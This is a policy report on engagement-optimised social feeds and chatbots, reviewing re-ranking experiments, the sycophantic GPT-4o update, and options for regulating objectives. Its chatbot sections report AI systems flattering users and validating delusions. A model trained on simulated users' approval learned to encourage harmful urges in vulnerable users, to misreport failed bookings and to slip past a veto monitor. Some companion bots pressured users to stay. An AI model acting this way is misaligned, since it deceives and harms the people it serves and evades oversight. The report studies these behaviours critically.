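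Reports conflict on whether making feeds less hostile reduced engagement. The 2024 version of the paper found no significant change in time spent, visits, likes or reposts. The Decoder's *study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* and ScienceBlog both report that, in the final version, participants with less hostile feeds spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts. ScienceBlog adds that these participants engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they did see.

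In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested more alternatives for longer. They assigned 9,386 US users to a control group or to one of five rankers, each of which altered users' Facebook, Reddit and X feeds together. The study ran for six months around the 2024 election. Its polarisation index combines feelings towards both parties with willingness to befriend people from the other side.

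| Ranker | What it did | Effect on polarisation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion and curiosity | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives defied expectations | Not significant |
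| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model expected both sides to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible news sources, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |

Across all five rankers, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between feelings towards one's own party and the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees out of 100, which would offset about two and a half years of its long-run rise in the US. The researchers tested ten main outcomes, so at least one was fairly likely to pass the 5% significance test by chance. But all five estimates point the same way, and Piccardi and colleagues found an effect of similar size, so the result is probably real. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

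The rankers also made users' reported experiences slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of this decline. The ranker estimated to reduce polarisation most was therefore also one that people liked less, and a legislator would have to decide whether the reduction justified the worse experience.

Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. The increase on X suggests that its own ranking was not the best possible one for holding attention. Stray and colleagues conclude that some platforms could do better for society without reducing use. But their extension worked only on desktop computers, so it would have missed any shift to or from phones, where most social media use takes place.

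They call the results sustainable, meaning that a platform could keep these rankers running. They did not test whether attitudes would stay changed after the rankers were removed.

### A sleep reminder that changed the feed

A feed that keeps learning can also learn from an intervention. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video apps ran a campaign to reduce late-night use, in which 28 celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the app added a bonus to these clips' ranking scores for users in a treatment group. The bonus ended for each user once one of the clips had appeared in their feed.

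*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 users from the treatment group with 100,000 from the control group. During the campaign week, the treatment group's night use was 14.75% higher and its total use was 2.18% higher. Total use stayed around 1% higher for six weeks after the campaign ended, and night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

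The treatment group's recommendations also changed. Over those eight weeks, the share of games was 3.9% larger than in the control group, and the share of books was 2.4% smaller. Types of video that tended to appear alongside celebrity videos generally gained share, while unrelated types lost it.

Luo and colleagues think the system discovered a taste that users already had. It had rarely shown some users celebrity videos, so it had little evidence of whether those users liked them. The reminders supplied that evidence, and after its next update the system recommended more videos of the same kind. In support, the researchers point out that use of live streams, which the recommender did not control, stayed the same.

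That explanation is plausible, but the researchers could not observe the updates, and some of their evidence for it is weak. Celebrity videos gained only 0.6% in share after the campaign, much less than games. The theory predicts the largest effects among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, and the estimates point that way but are not statistically significant. Users also became more likely to watch what the app recommended in almost every category, which could mean that the matching improved or simply that users were more willing to watch. The figures imply a 93% increase in night use among people who saw a reminder only because of the bonus, which is a large effect to attribute to one clip of under thirty seconds.

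Whatever the mechanism, the experiment is a warning about rules that require feeds to carry healthy messages. Such a rule changes what the feed shows, but the system can still learn from people's reactions and use them to hold attention. A one-week test would also have missed most of what happened. Regulators could ask companies to exclude reactions to these messages from training, but nobody has tested whether that would prevent the effect.

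Even this experiment does not establish a lasting change in what people want. After the bonus ended, the treatment group was still getting different recommendations from the control group. Its members may have stayed up later because the feed suited them better, even if their tastes had not changed. The same problem affects the experiment on X, where new follows changed the feed. To isolate a preference shift, researchers would need to show both groups the same posts afterwards and compare their choices, which none of the experiments above did.

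### What other objectives cost

Platforms care most about retention, or whether users keep coming back. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, reviewed public evidence on retention with people from the industry. They found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement improves it. They also found that platforms can improve it further by adding measures of quality and surveys about individual posts to the ranking.

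Companies may be reluctant to change a feed's objective because the gains can be slow to appear. In one Facebook experiment, people who were sent far fewer notifications visited less at first, but after about a year they were using the app more than the comparison group. The experiment changed notifications rather than ranking, but a company that judges a new ranking objective by a two-week test could similarly reject a change that would eventually benefit it.

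Use fell sharply when Guess and colleagues removed ranking altogether. In the simulations in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a chronological feed led to an average loss of 1.5 retweets per user, though engagement rose in a third of the runs. The narrower changes that Stray and colleagues tested changed use by well under a minute a day on each platform. They did not measure advertising revenue, and neither did Piccardi, Gauthier or their colleagues. A minute of scrolling may be worth more or less to advertisers after the feed changes, so time spent is only a rough guide to what a new objective would cost.

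### What could replace engagement, and how people could game it

Most proposals would add a signal to the weighted ranking formula and leave some engagement in.

| Signal | Data it needs | How it could be gamed |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of value | Some users' answers about individual posts, and a model to predict everyone else's | The platform picks convenient questions or moments to ask; organised groups answer to promote their own posts |
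| Quality ratings | Trained raters, expert lists of sources or an automatic classifier | Writers copy the surface features that score well; whoever draws up the list favours allies |
| Approval across opposed groups | Reactions from enough people in each group, and a way to tell the groups apart | People pose as members of the other group |
| Requests in natural language | Users' written requests, and a model's judgement of how well each post fits them | Creators tailor posts to common requests; the platform gives requests a tiny weight |

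The last column is mostly inference. In the re-ranking experiments, only the participants' feeds changed, so creators had no reason to adapt. Stray and colleagues expect larger benefits if a whole platform switched, because creators would then have a reason to write more constructively. The same incentive would lead some of them to write posts that a classifier rates as compassionate but that aren't. This is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once it becomes a target. Facebook ran into this in 2018, when it used comments as a sign of friends talking and got more arguments.

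Users also manipulate the signals that feeds rely on, not necessarily with bad motives. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. The paper is mainly theoretical, and proves that under certain conditions, campaigns to boost overlooked creators improve recommendations for a neglected minority without making anyone else's worse. A platform that filtered out all coordinated behaviour would also block these campaigns.

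Cross-group approval is meant to be harder to manipulate, because a post needs support from people who usually disagree. Suppose 90% of left-wing users and 30% of right-wing users approve of post A, while 55% of each group approve of post B. If the groups are the same size, ranking by average approval puts A first, at 60% to 55%. Ranking by the lower group's approval puts B first, at 55% to 30%. To put A first again, left-wing users would have to control about 42% of the accounts that the platform counts as right-wing. That would be difficult on a big topic but much easier on a local one with only a few dozen raters. The Diverse Approval ranker used a language model to predict votes instead of collecting them, so its rankings depend on how well the model predicts each side's approval.

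A more basic problem with surveys and user controls is that they produce little data, because few people answer surveys or use buttons such as "see less often". In *CTRL-Rec*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025) try to get more information from each request by letting users type what they want, such as respectful posts from a different perspective. The system predicts how well each post fits the request and adds that prediction to the ranking formula as another weighted term.

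To predict how well a film fits a user's request, the system uses a model trained to imitate a language model's judgements of how well films matched 220,000 simulated requests. The trained model needs much less computing power than the language model, so the system can apply a request to a whole catalogue instead of only reordering the few items already chosen for the feed. In a trial with 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, people felt more in control and more satisfied, and engagement did not fall. Nineteen film enthusiasts are a small and receptive sample, and films do not compete for attention as political posts do. A law that let users type requests would also have to specify how much those requests counted, as it would for a "worth my time" term.

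## What happens when chatbots are trained on user approval

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. This is probably the best-documented case of user approval making a chatbot behave badly. OpenAI published two accounts of it, and New York Times reporters later added details from interviews with current and former employees.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

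The update combined several changes, including changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data. One added a reward signal to reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. In its second account, on 2 May, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial by itself. Its early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

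Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.20 higher than a flattering one, while each of two new signals scores the flattering answer 0.15 higher. Adding either new signal alone leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.05, so an engineer who tested them one at a time would have approved both. Together, they put the flattering answer ahead by 0.10.

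Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that OpenAI's engineers narrowed many candidate versions of ChatGPT to the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, then tested these on some users. Users preferred one version's replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

The staff responsible for ChatGPT's tone had doubts about that version, but the sources disagree on how specific these were. OpenAI said that some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, staff had noticed the problem even though the tests missed it, and managers overruled a correct warning. In both accounts, the company had no sycophancy test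 in its launch process and released the version because of good results from trial users.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery, and OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

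In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. The company promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction and to let users choose among several personalities. In the second account, it promised to block launches over problems such as sycophancy even when trial users were happy, to add sycophancy tests, and to announce even subtle updates. Neither account explains how the company would measure long-term satisfaction. They also do not compare the same model trained with and without the new signal, so outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's explanation of the cause.

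The new signal can't be the whole explanation, because the version OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, complained at the time about "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI kept the restored version because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding.

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. The company then estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. These figures do not show how many of them the chatbot had made worse.

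Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt that they had lost a friend. By mid-October Altman was ready to accommodate them, and customers could choose a friendlier personality. That month the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Six months after the rollback, the company was again under pressure to raise the kind of metric that had favoured the sycophantic version.

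### Chai's reward for keeping people talking

Other companies had openly optimised for engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments at Chai Research, whose app lets people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The chatbot was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that is tiny by current standards. The team had fine-tuned it on novels because training it on ordinary dialogue made it dull.

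For each message, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies, and the app sent the user the one that a reward model scored highest. The team trained three versions of the reward model on the app's logs. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another predicted whether the user would accept the reply instead of pressing a button to get a different one, and the third combined the two. The team compared each version with the same chatbot without a reward model, using separate groups of new users over thirty days.

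| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures have a margin of about 4.5 points either way. They are relative changes, so a 30% rise could mean an increase from 10% of users to 13%, or from 2% to 2.6%. The paper also reads like a draft, with an "X" in a few places where a number should be.

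Even so, the table is useful because it shows that a design can affect session length and return visits differently. Rewarding continued conversation produced the longest sessions, but rewarding acceptable replies had twice the effect on whether people came back. A rule against optimising for session length would have prohibited the first design but allowed the second. The second might well be the better product, since people tend to return to a chatbot that gives fewer bad answers. Irvine and colleagues didn't measure anything that could show whether it was, such as users' well-being or whether they wanted to spend their evenings differently after a month.

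Chai's method also left the chatbot's own parameters unchanged. The reward model chose among finished replies while the user waited. A law that covered only how companies train chatbots might not apply to this method, unless its definition of training also covered the reward model.

### What models learned from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on the approval of simulated users, because it would be unethical to run such an experiment on real people in crisis. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, other language models supplied the thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers updated the model to produce more of what had received approval. They repeated this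 until approval stopped rising.

| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful urge, such as drug use | To encourage the urge |
| Booking a trip | No mention that the booking tool had failed | To report a successful booking, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky act | A good experience after the user went ahead | To leave out the drawbacks |
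| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only some users vulnerable, meaning that they would reward the model for encouraging a harmful urge. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. At that rate, an auditor who read 30 random conversations would have a 55% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

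One of the two remedies the researchers tried was mixing standard safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. But it improved the model's results on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a regulator relying on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

The other remedy was a veto, in which a second language model read each conversation and removed those it judged harmful before the next update. This often helped, but it failed in two ways. In the therapy and political settings, the veto model could recognise the harmful replies and removed many of them, but the borderline conversations it let through were enough to teach the chatbot harmful behaviour. In the booking and advice settings, the harm was too subtle for the veto model to catch reliably. With the veto in place, the booking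 chatbot stopped inventing successful bookings and instead learned to discourage people from travelling, which is harder to detect.

These results depend on how the simulated users behaved, and the researchers chose settings where they expected problems. They concede that the advice setting is unrealistic. Real users may also give low ratings to a chatbot that encourages their worst impulses, and a company would presumably use more than one reward signal. The 2% result makes the study harder to dismiss because it does not depend on most users rewarding harmful behaviour. But like the simulations of feeds, the study provides little evidence of how often deployed systems behave this way.

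### Flattering advice and the people who receive it

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied the effect on real people. They first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all from cases where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models took the poster's side in 51% of these cases. Reddit users aren't an ideal moral authority, but their harshness alone can't easily explain a gap this large.

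The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of these conflicts and read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the community. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table gives the difference between those who got flattery and those who did not.

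| Experiment | Felt they were in the right | Willing to apologise or make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the style of reply | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, varying the supposed author | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | +25% | −10% |

The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, but still clear. A warm or machine-like style made no significant difference to either outcome, and neither did telling people that the reply came from an AI. The latter result weakens the case for rules that rely on labels.

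Participants nevertheless liked the flattering replies better. In two of the experiments, they rated these replies about 9% higher in quality, according to a preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained a chatbot on such ratings, or on return visits, would reward the replies that made people less willing to apologise.

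The main weakness of the live experiment is that it had no group that talked to neither chatbot, so the results can't show whether flattery made people more stubborn or candour made them less so. The experiment also measured intentions rather than actions, straight after one conversation. Someone who feels vindicated then may still apologise later.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, looked at ordinary use instead. The researchers had the company's Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They were looking for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that were not really their own, or acting against their values.

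Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made things up, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of those about software. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, then came back to say they regretted it. Most people who had adopted a false belief kept believing it, so a company that waited for complaints would miss them.

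The researchers also found that, among conversations users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. This fits what Cheng and colleagues found, but it is only a correlation. A person in distress may be grateful for good reasons, and Sharma and colleagues accept that some people may want to hand over decisions. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

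The classification is rough. Claude's judgement was within one step of a human's in over 95% of cases, but the scale has only four steps, so calling a mild case moderate would count as a match. The researchers could see only the potential for harm in most cases. In 0.048% of conversations they found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief, and they consider this figure a lower bound.

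### Companions that resist goodbyes, and a month of daily conversation

Companion chatbots have a more obvious commercial reason to keep people attached. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. The companions coaxed them into talking longer, claimed to need their care and escalated the relationship unprompted. One companion threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship.

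Most of the participants shared excerpts from their chats, so the findings do not depend on memory alone. But the researchers recruited through online communities and approached people who had already posted about their experiences. A sample of sixteen such people can show that this behaviour happens, but not how common it is. We also can't tell from the chats why it happens. A chatbot's plea to stay might come from a reward for longer conversations, from instructions the company wrote, or from the many love stories in the model's training data. A law on training objectives would cover only the first of these causes.

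Users of these apps also describe benefits. Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Frictionless Love*, collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities about AI companions and found 8,207 descriptions of particular interactions. From these they extracted 11,245 benefits and 10,852 harms. Support of some kind featured in 73% of the interactions.

Some posts about non-romantic companions also suggested disruption to daily life or offline relationships. Signs of it appeared in 25% of posts about companions in the role of a coach, among the highest rates for any role. The researchers inferred these signs from what people wrote, not from clinical diagnoses. People who post on such forums are also likely to have stronger feelings about their companions, good or bad, than people who don't. The near-equal totals therefore don't mean that benefits and harms balance out for the average user.

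The most direct evidence of a preference shift comes from a study of general-purpose ChatGPT that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 981 people talked to GPT-4o for five minutes a day over 28 days. Some had to discuss personal matters, others impersonal ones, and the rest could talk about anything. At the start and the end, everyone said whether they would rather talk to a person or an AI about personal issues.

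In the group that discussed personal matters, the preference for a person fell by 10.3% and the preference for an AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who could choose their topic, the fall was 5.4% and the rise 9.5%. The changes were negligible in the group that discussed impersonal matters, so the passage of a month or growing used to the software is unlikely to explain the result.

This study comes closer than any of the feed experiments to measuring a change in what people want, because the researchers asked about the preference itself. But everyone used the same model, so the study can show that personal conversations with GPT-4o shifted preferences, but not that training on approval was the reason. A blunter chatbot that was also available at any hour might have had the same effect. The study also relied on self-reports and collected the last ones at the end of the 28 days, so it doesn't show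 whether the shift lasted or whether people actually saw less of their friends.

Even so, twenty-eight days is long for this field. Cheng and colleagues' participants had a single conversation, and Sharma and colleagues had to judge each conversation in isolation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in the month-long study, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more. To tell which, researchers would have to assign people to different amounts of use, or to differently trained models, and follow them for much longer.

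### Other sources of sycophancy, and the companies' defence

Removing users' ratings from training would not remove sycophancy. Paid raters also like agreement, and models can learn sycophancy from the text they are trained on before any rating takes place. Williams and colleagues note that researchers have not worked out how much sycophancy comes from each source. They also cite a study with real people by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which training on paid raters' feedback led models to mislead those raters about factual and coding questions. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that its developers had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and found that it also sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher.

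User ratings carry a special risk because the person giving the rating is also the person in the conversation. A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only what pleases raters on average. But a conversation can reveal that a user is lonely or gullible, and a model trained on user ratings can learn what pleases such people. A ban on user ratings would remove this risk but also discard useful information. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and Chai's users came back more when the app avoided replies like those that people had rejected.

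OpenAI also denies that it is trying to hold people's attention. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), it said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came for, and that less time in the product was often a good sign. It had changed how it used feedback and begun suggesting breaks during long sessions. On the page about its research with MIT, OpenAI says that it did not design ChatGPT to replace human relationships, but that some people may use it that way.

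In the same August statement, the company said it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. This is reasonable to measure, but it is also one of the measures on which the sycophantic version of GPT-4o beat the other candidates. A company can therefore choose which version to release based on usage, even if usage plays no part in training.

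## Arguments for and against regulating objectives instead of outputs

Lawmakers could respond to sycophantic chatbots by prohibiting flattering replies, or by restricting what companies reward in training and which measures they use to choose a version for release. Two proposed US state laws take the first approach. New York's S9051 would ban chatbots whose outputs put flattery first, and California's SB 1119 would ban "excessively sycophantic" responses. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, objects in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that one user may find "please" and "thank you" polite while another finds them sycophantic. This objection has less force against a rule about training, because a regulator doesn't have to decide what counts as flattery to check whether a company used thumbs-up ratings as a reward.

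### The case for regulating objectives

Harm can build up over many exchanges that are each harmless. If a feed of ordinary clips keeps someone watching for an extra ten minutes every night, they lose about 61 hours a year, and no single clip is to blame. Moehring and colleagues list lost sleep and compulsive use among the harms that can arise "even if no particular item is objectionable". Albert, Sax and Helberger argue in *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) that EU law does not deal with this well. The rules on manipulative design in the Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online platforms, and in older consumer law concern whether a design distorted particular decisions.

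The evidence for this argument is uneven. Moehring and colleagues cite strong evidence that heavy social media use reduces teenagers' sleep, but they describe the link to engagement-based ranking only as plausible. The argument also shows only that lawmakers should look beyond single outputs, which they could do by restricting autoplay or late-night notifications without regulating any objective.

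Scale is another reason to regulate the objective. If 100 million users each see 200 posts a day, a regulator who sampled one in a million of those 20 billion views would still have 20,000 posts to read each day. The formula that selects the posts may have only fifteen terms, as X's does. But a badly chosen rule about the formula would also affect all 20 billion views.

Regulators who restrict what a system optimises, rather than what it outputs, may not have to judge speech. A ban on tuning feeds for time spent would apply equally to posts about jazz and posts that provoke outrage, and a US federal judge has distinguished this kind of optimisation from ranking that conveys a point of view. The argument works better for rules that remove something from an objective than for rules that add something. If a law required feeds to promote compassionate or credible posts, someone would have to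 define compassion or credibility. Even removing something from an objective changes which posts people see, so a government that could predict the effects might use a neutral-looking rule to help its allies.

Companies also measure their objectives precisely. Moehring and colleagues note that a platform may track thousands of metrics but judge its product teams by only a few, which reveal its priorities. A regulator who asked for those few metrics would probably learn more than one who asked about risk in general. The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their own design, but Albert and colleagues report that over three rounds of assessments, the platforms largely avoided the subject of engagement-based ranking and tended to focus on "bad actors". However, a company could judge its teams by one set of metrics and publish another, so Moehring and colleagues want independent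 audits.

### The case against

An objective that is harmful in one product can be useful in another. Daily return visits may be a good goal for a language course and a bad one for a companion chatbot. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that rules become less precise the further upstream they apply, and that harms which depend on context are better handled close to the point of use, though this takes more monitoring. But the paper uses "upstream" to mean the suppliers of chips, cloud computing and data. A company that runs a feed is well downstream and knows its own product, so the warning applies less to it than to a general chatbot model that thousands of other firms build on.

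Lawmakers could allow for context by replacing a ban with a presumption. *Breaking the extractive digital business model* (Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat, 2026), a position paper for a network of European digital rights groups, proposes a "grey list" of practices that the law would presume unfair. One example is continually adjusting recommendations or notifications to maximise time spent. A company could rebut the presumption by showing that its design did not impair users' autonomy, exploit their vulnerability or make it harder for them to stop.

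Much would depend on how hard that is to prove. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that addiction is hard to distinguish from engagement and that its causes are hard to establish. This uncertainty protects the company when the regulator has to prove harm, but under a presumption it would count against the company, and the grey list could come close to a ban.

A trained model may also fail to pursue the objective its developers gave it. Chatbots can learn sycophancy from ordinary text before anyone rates their replies. These are good reasons to test behaviour as well, but not to ignore objectives, since Chai's experiments showed that the choice of reward can change how people use a chatbot.

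Goodhart's law is a more serious problem, because a company can replace a banned signal with one that correlates with it. Suppose a law prohibits ranking by predicted watch time, and the company finds a substitute that has a correlation of 0.6 with it. If the two measures are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and they rise together in a straight line on average), posts that score two standard deviations above average on the substitute will be 1.2 above average on watch time. The feed keeps 60% of the effect. With two such substitutes that are unrelated to each other, the best combination keeps more:

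share of the effect kept = √(0.6² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.85

Banning individual ranking signals would achieve little because a company could substitute others. A rule about the metrics a company uses to decide which ranking changes to keep would be harder to evade. However, the company's revenue might still rise with time spent, so choosing changes that raise revenue could also favour those that increase time spent, and a law could hardly stop the company from measuring revenue. Developers could evade output rules in a similar way. A chatbot trained to avoid the phrases that a regulator's test counts as flattery might learn to flatter in other words.

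Regulators who choose an objective could also be deciding what people ought to want. ITIF points out that users prefer affirming chatbots, and that many preferred algorithmic feeds when Meta offered chronological ones in 2023. But the dispute is partly about whether such preferences are a good guide to what systems should optimise. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the participants who liked flattering replies were also less willing to apologise after reading them.

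Moehring and colleagues try to avoid paternalism by defining "long-term user value" in terms of users' own "deliberative, forward-looking preferences or aspirations", which each platform would identify for itself. This reduces the regulator's role, but the law would still rank users' considered answers above their clicks. For children, platforms could also follow guidance from public health authorities, which reflects what experts think children need. Without any rule, though, companies make these choices themselves.

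Finally, rules written for today's methods may soon be out of date. A duty to publish ranking weights works only if a feed has them. Moehring and colleagues describe a design in which engineers assign values to users' past actions and train a neural network to produce the score directly. The important numbers are then in the training labels. Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat propose a general duty of "structural fairness", which they say does not depend on any particular technology. Such a duty would last longer, but companies would find it harder to tell what it required. ITIF expects vague duties to lead to expensive lawsuits and to make companies withhold useful material on subjects such as mental health and sexuality.

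### Rules on means, results and management

Most of these objections apply to laws that specify which objective or signal companies must use, but regulators have other options. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) divide regulation into three kinds. A regulator can prescribe the means a firm uses, set the results it must achieve, or require it to plan how it will manage a problem. The table applies this scheme to feeds.

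| Kind of rule | In a meat plant | For a feed | Works best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means | Use specified equipment | Do not rank by predicted watch time | Firms are alike and their methods are stable |
| Results | Keep Salmonella below a limit | Keep teenagers' use after midnight below a limit | Regulators can measure results cheaply |
| Management | Identify hazards, set limits and monitor them | Study the effects of the objective and act on the findings | Firms differ and results are hard to measure |

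Feeds and chatbots mostly meet the conditions for management rules. The products differ, companies change them constantly, and preference shifts are expensive to measure. Companies also know much more than regulators about how their systems affect use. But platforms can easily count how many accounts are active after midnight, so a rule on results could work for late-night use if they know users' ages. Some rules on means may also be simple enough to last. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's summary, EU guidelines on protecting minors advise platforms to prioritise children's explicit signals over behavioural ones.

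Companies' internal knowledge helps the public only if they have a reason to seek it and act on it. Coglianese and Lazer use an example to show how regulation can discourage both. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that a study will reveal a way to gain $1 million. The study is worth $100,000 to the firm, which will pay for it if it costs less than that. Now add a 10% chance that the study will reveal a problem that the regulator will force the firm to fix for $2 million. The expected value falls to −$100,000, so the firm doesn't do the study. A platform deciding whether to investigate how its feed affects users' sleep could face the same choice.

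Coglianese and Lazer therefore recommend requiring firms both to plan and to carry out their plans when neither is profitable. Massachusetts required only plans for reducing toxic chemicals, and in one survey about 80% of facilities still reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. The state aimed for projects that made economic sense for the firms. Platforms might similarly adopt ranking changes that improve retention, but they have little reason to make changes that permanently reduce use.

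Regulators also need to tell serious plans from those written only to satisfy a requirement. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 2002 US government report which found that meat inspectors typically lacked the expertise to evaluate the plans they were checking. Staff evaluating experiments on a feed would need training in statistics and machine learning.

### Regulating measured effects on users

A middle option is to let companies choose their objectives but hold them responsible for measured effects on groups of users. Moehring and colleagues recommend that countries outside the United States require platforms to measure and publish the total harm their recommender systems do to at-risk groups. For example, a platform might combine the share of users who are active late at night with survey answers about sleep and regret. A regulator could go further and set limits on these figures.

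Moehring and colleagues propose long-term "holdout" experiments to test whether design changes caused an effect. Each year, the platform would freeze the feed's design for one group of users for at least twelve months while everyone else received updates. It would then compare the groups' retention, satisfaction and well-being. An auditor would check that the platform had not neglected the frozen feed to make the new one look better.

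The groups would have to be large. Suppose 20% of users regret the time they spend. A platform would need about 25,000 survey answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of one percentage point. If one user in twenty answers, each group would need 500,000 people. Instagram could manage this, but a small companion app could not.

A holdout also compares only this year's feed with last year's. If both are equally bad for users, the experiment will show no difference. To judge the objective, the platform would have to give another group a feed optimised for a different objective.

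Still, this option deals with several of the objections. A company would gain nothing by replacing a banned signal with another, because the effect would count whichever signal produced it. Regulators would not need to understand the ranking formula, and a new kind of model would not make the rule obsolete. Regulators could also check some figures independently. Those in the UK and Australia already survey people about their online experiences without using platform data, although surveys alone can't show which design caused a problem.

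The main disadvantage is that regulators get the evidence only after the harm has occurred. Curl and Rozenshtein favour prevention when harm is hard to reverse. Responding afterwards lets lawmakers learn from experience, but people are harmed in the meantime. A twelve-month experiment is therefore better suited to regulating systems that waste people's time than systems that encourage self-harm. Regulators would still have to decide which effects count as harmful.

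### How the main proposals differ

*Better Feeds*, a report by Moehring and colleagues from an expert group convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, combines all these approaches. Under its proposals, platforms would have to disclose metrics, input data and the approximate size of each weight, offer a feed designed for long-term value, and make that feed the default for minors. A platform that did not know what would benefit minors would have to give them a non-personalised feed. The group opposes a general ban on personalisation because a feed can also use personal data to follow people's stated wishes.

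The proposal by Moehring and colleagues has a loophole because it would let each platform choose how to measure long-term value. One method they mention is tracking daily active use over time, so a platform could relabel an engagement metric as long-term value and keep optimising for it. They also insist that claims about long-term value must rest on wishes that users have expressed, and a law would need to make that condition binding.

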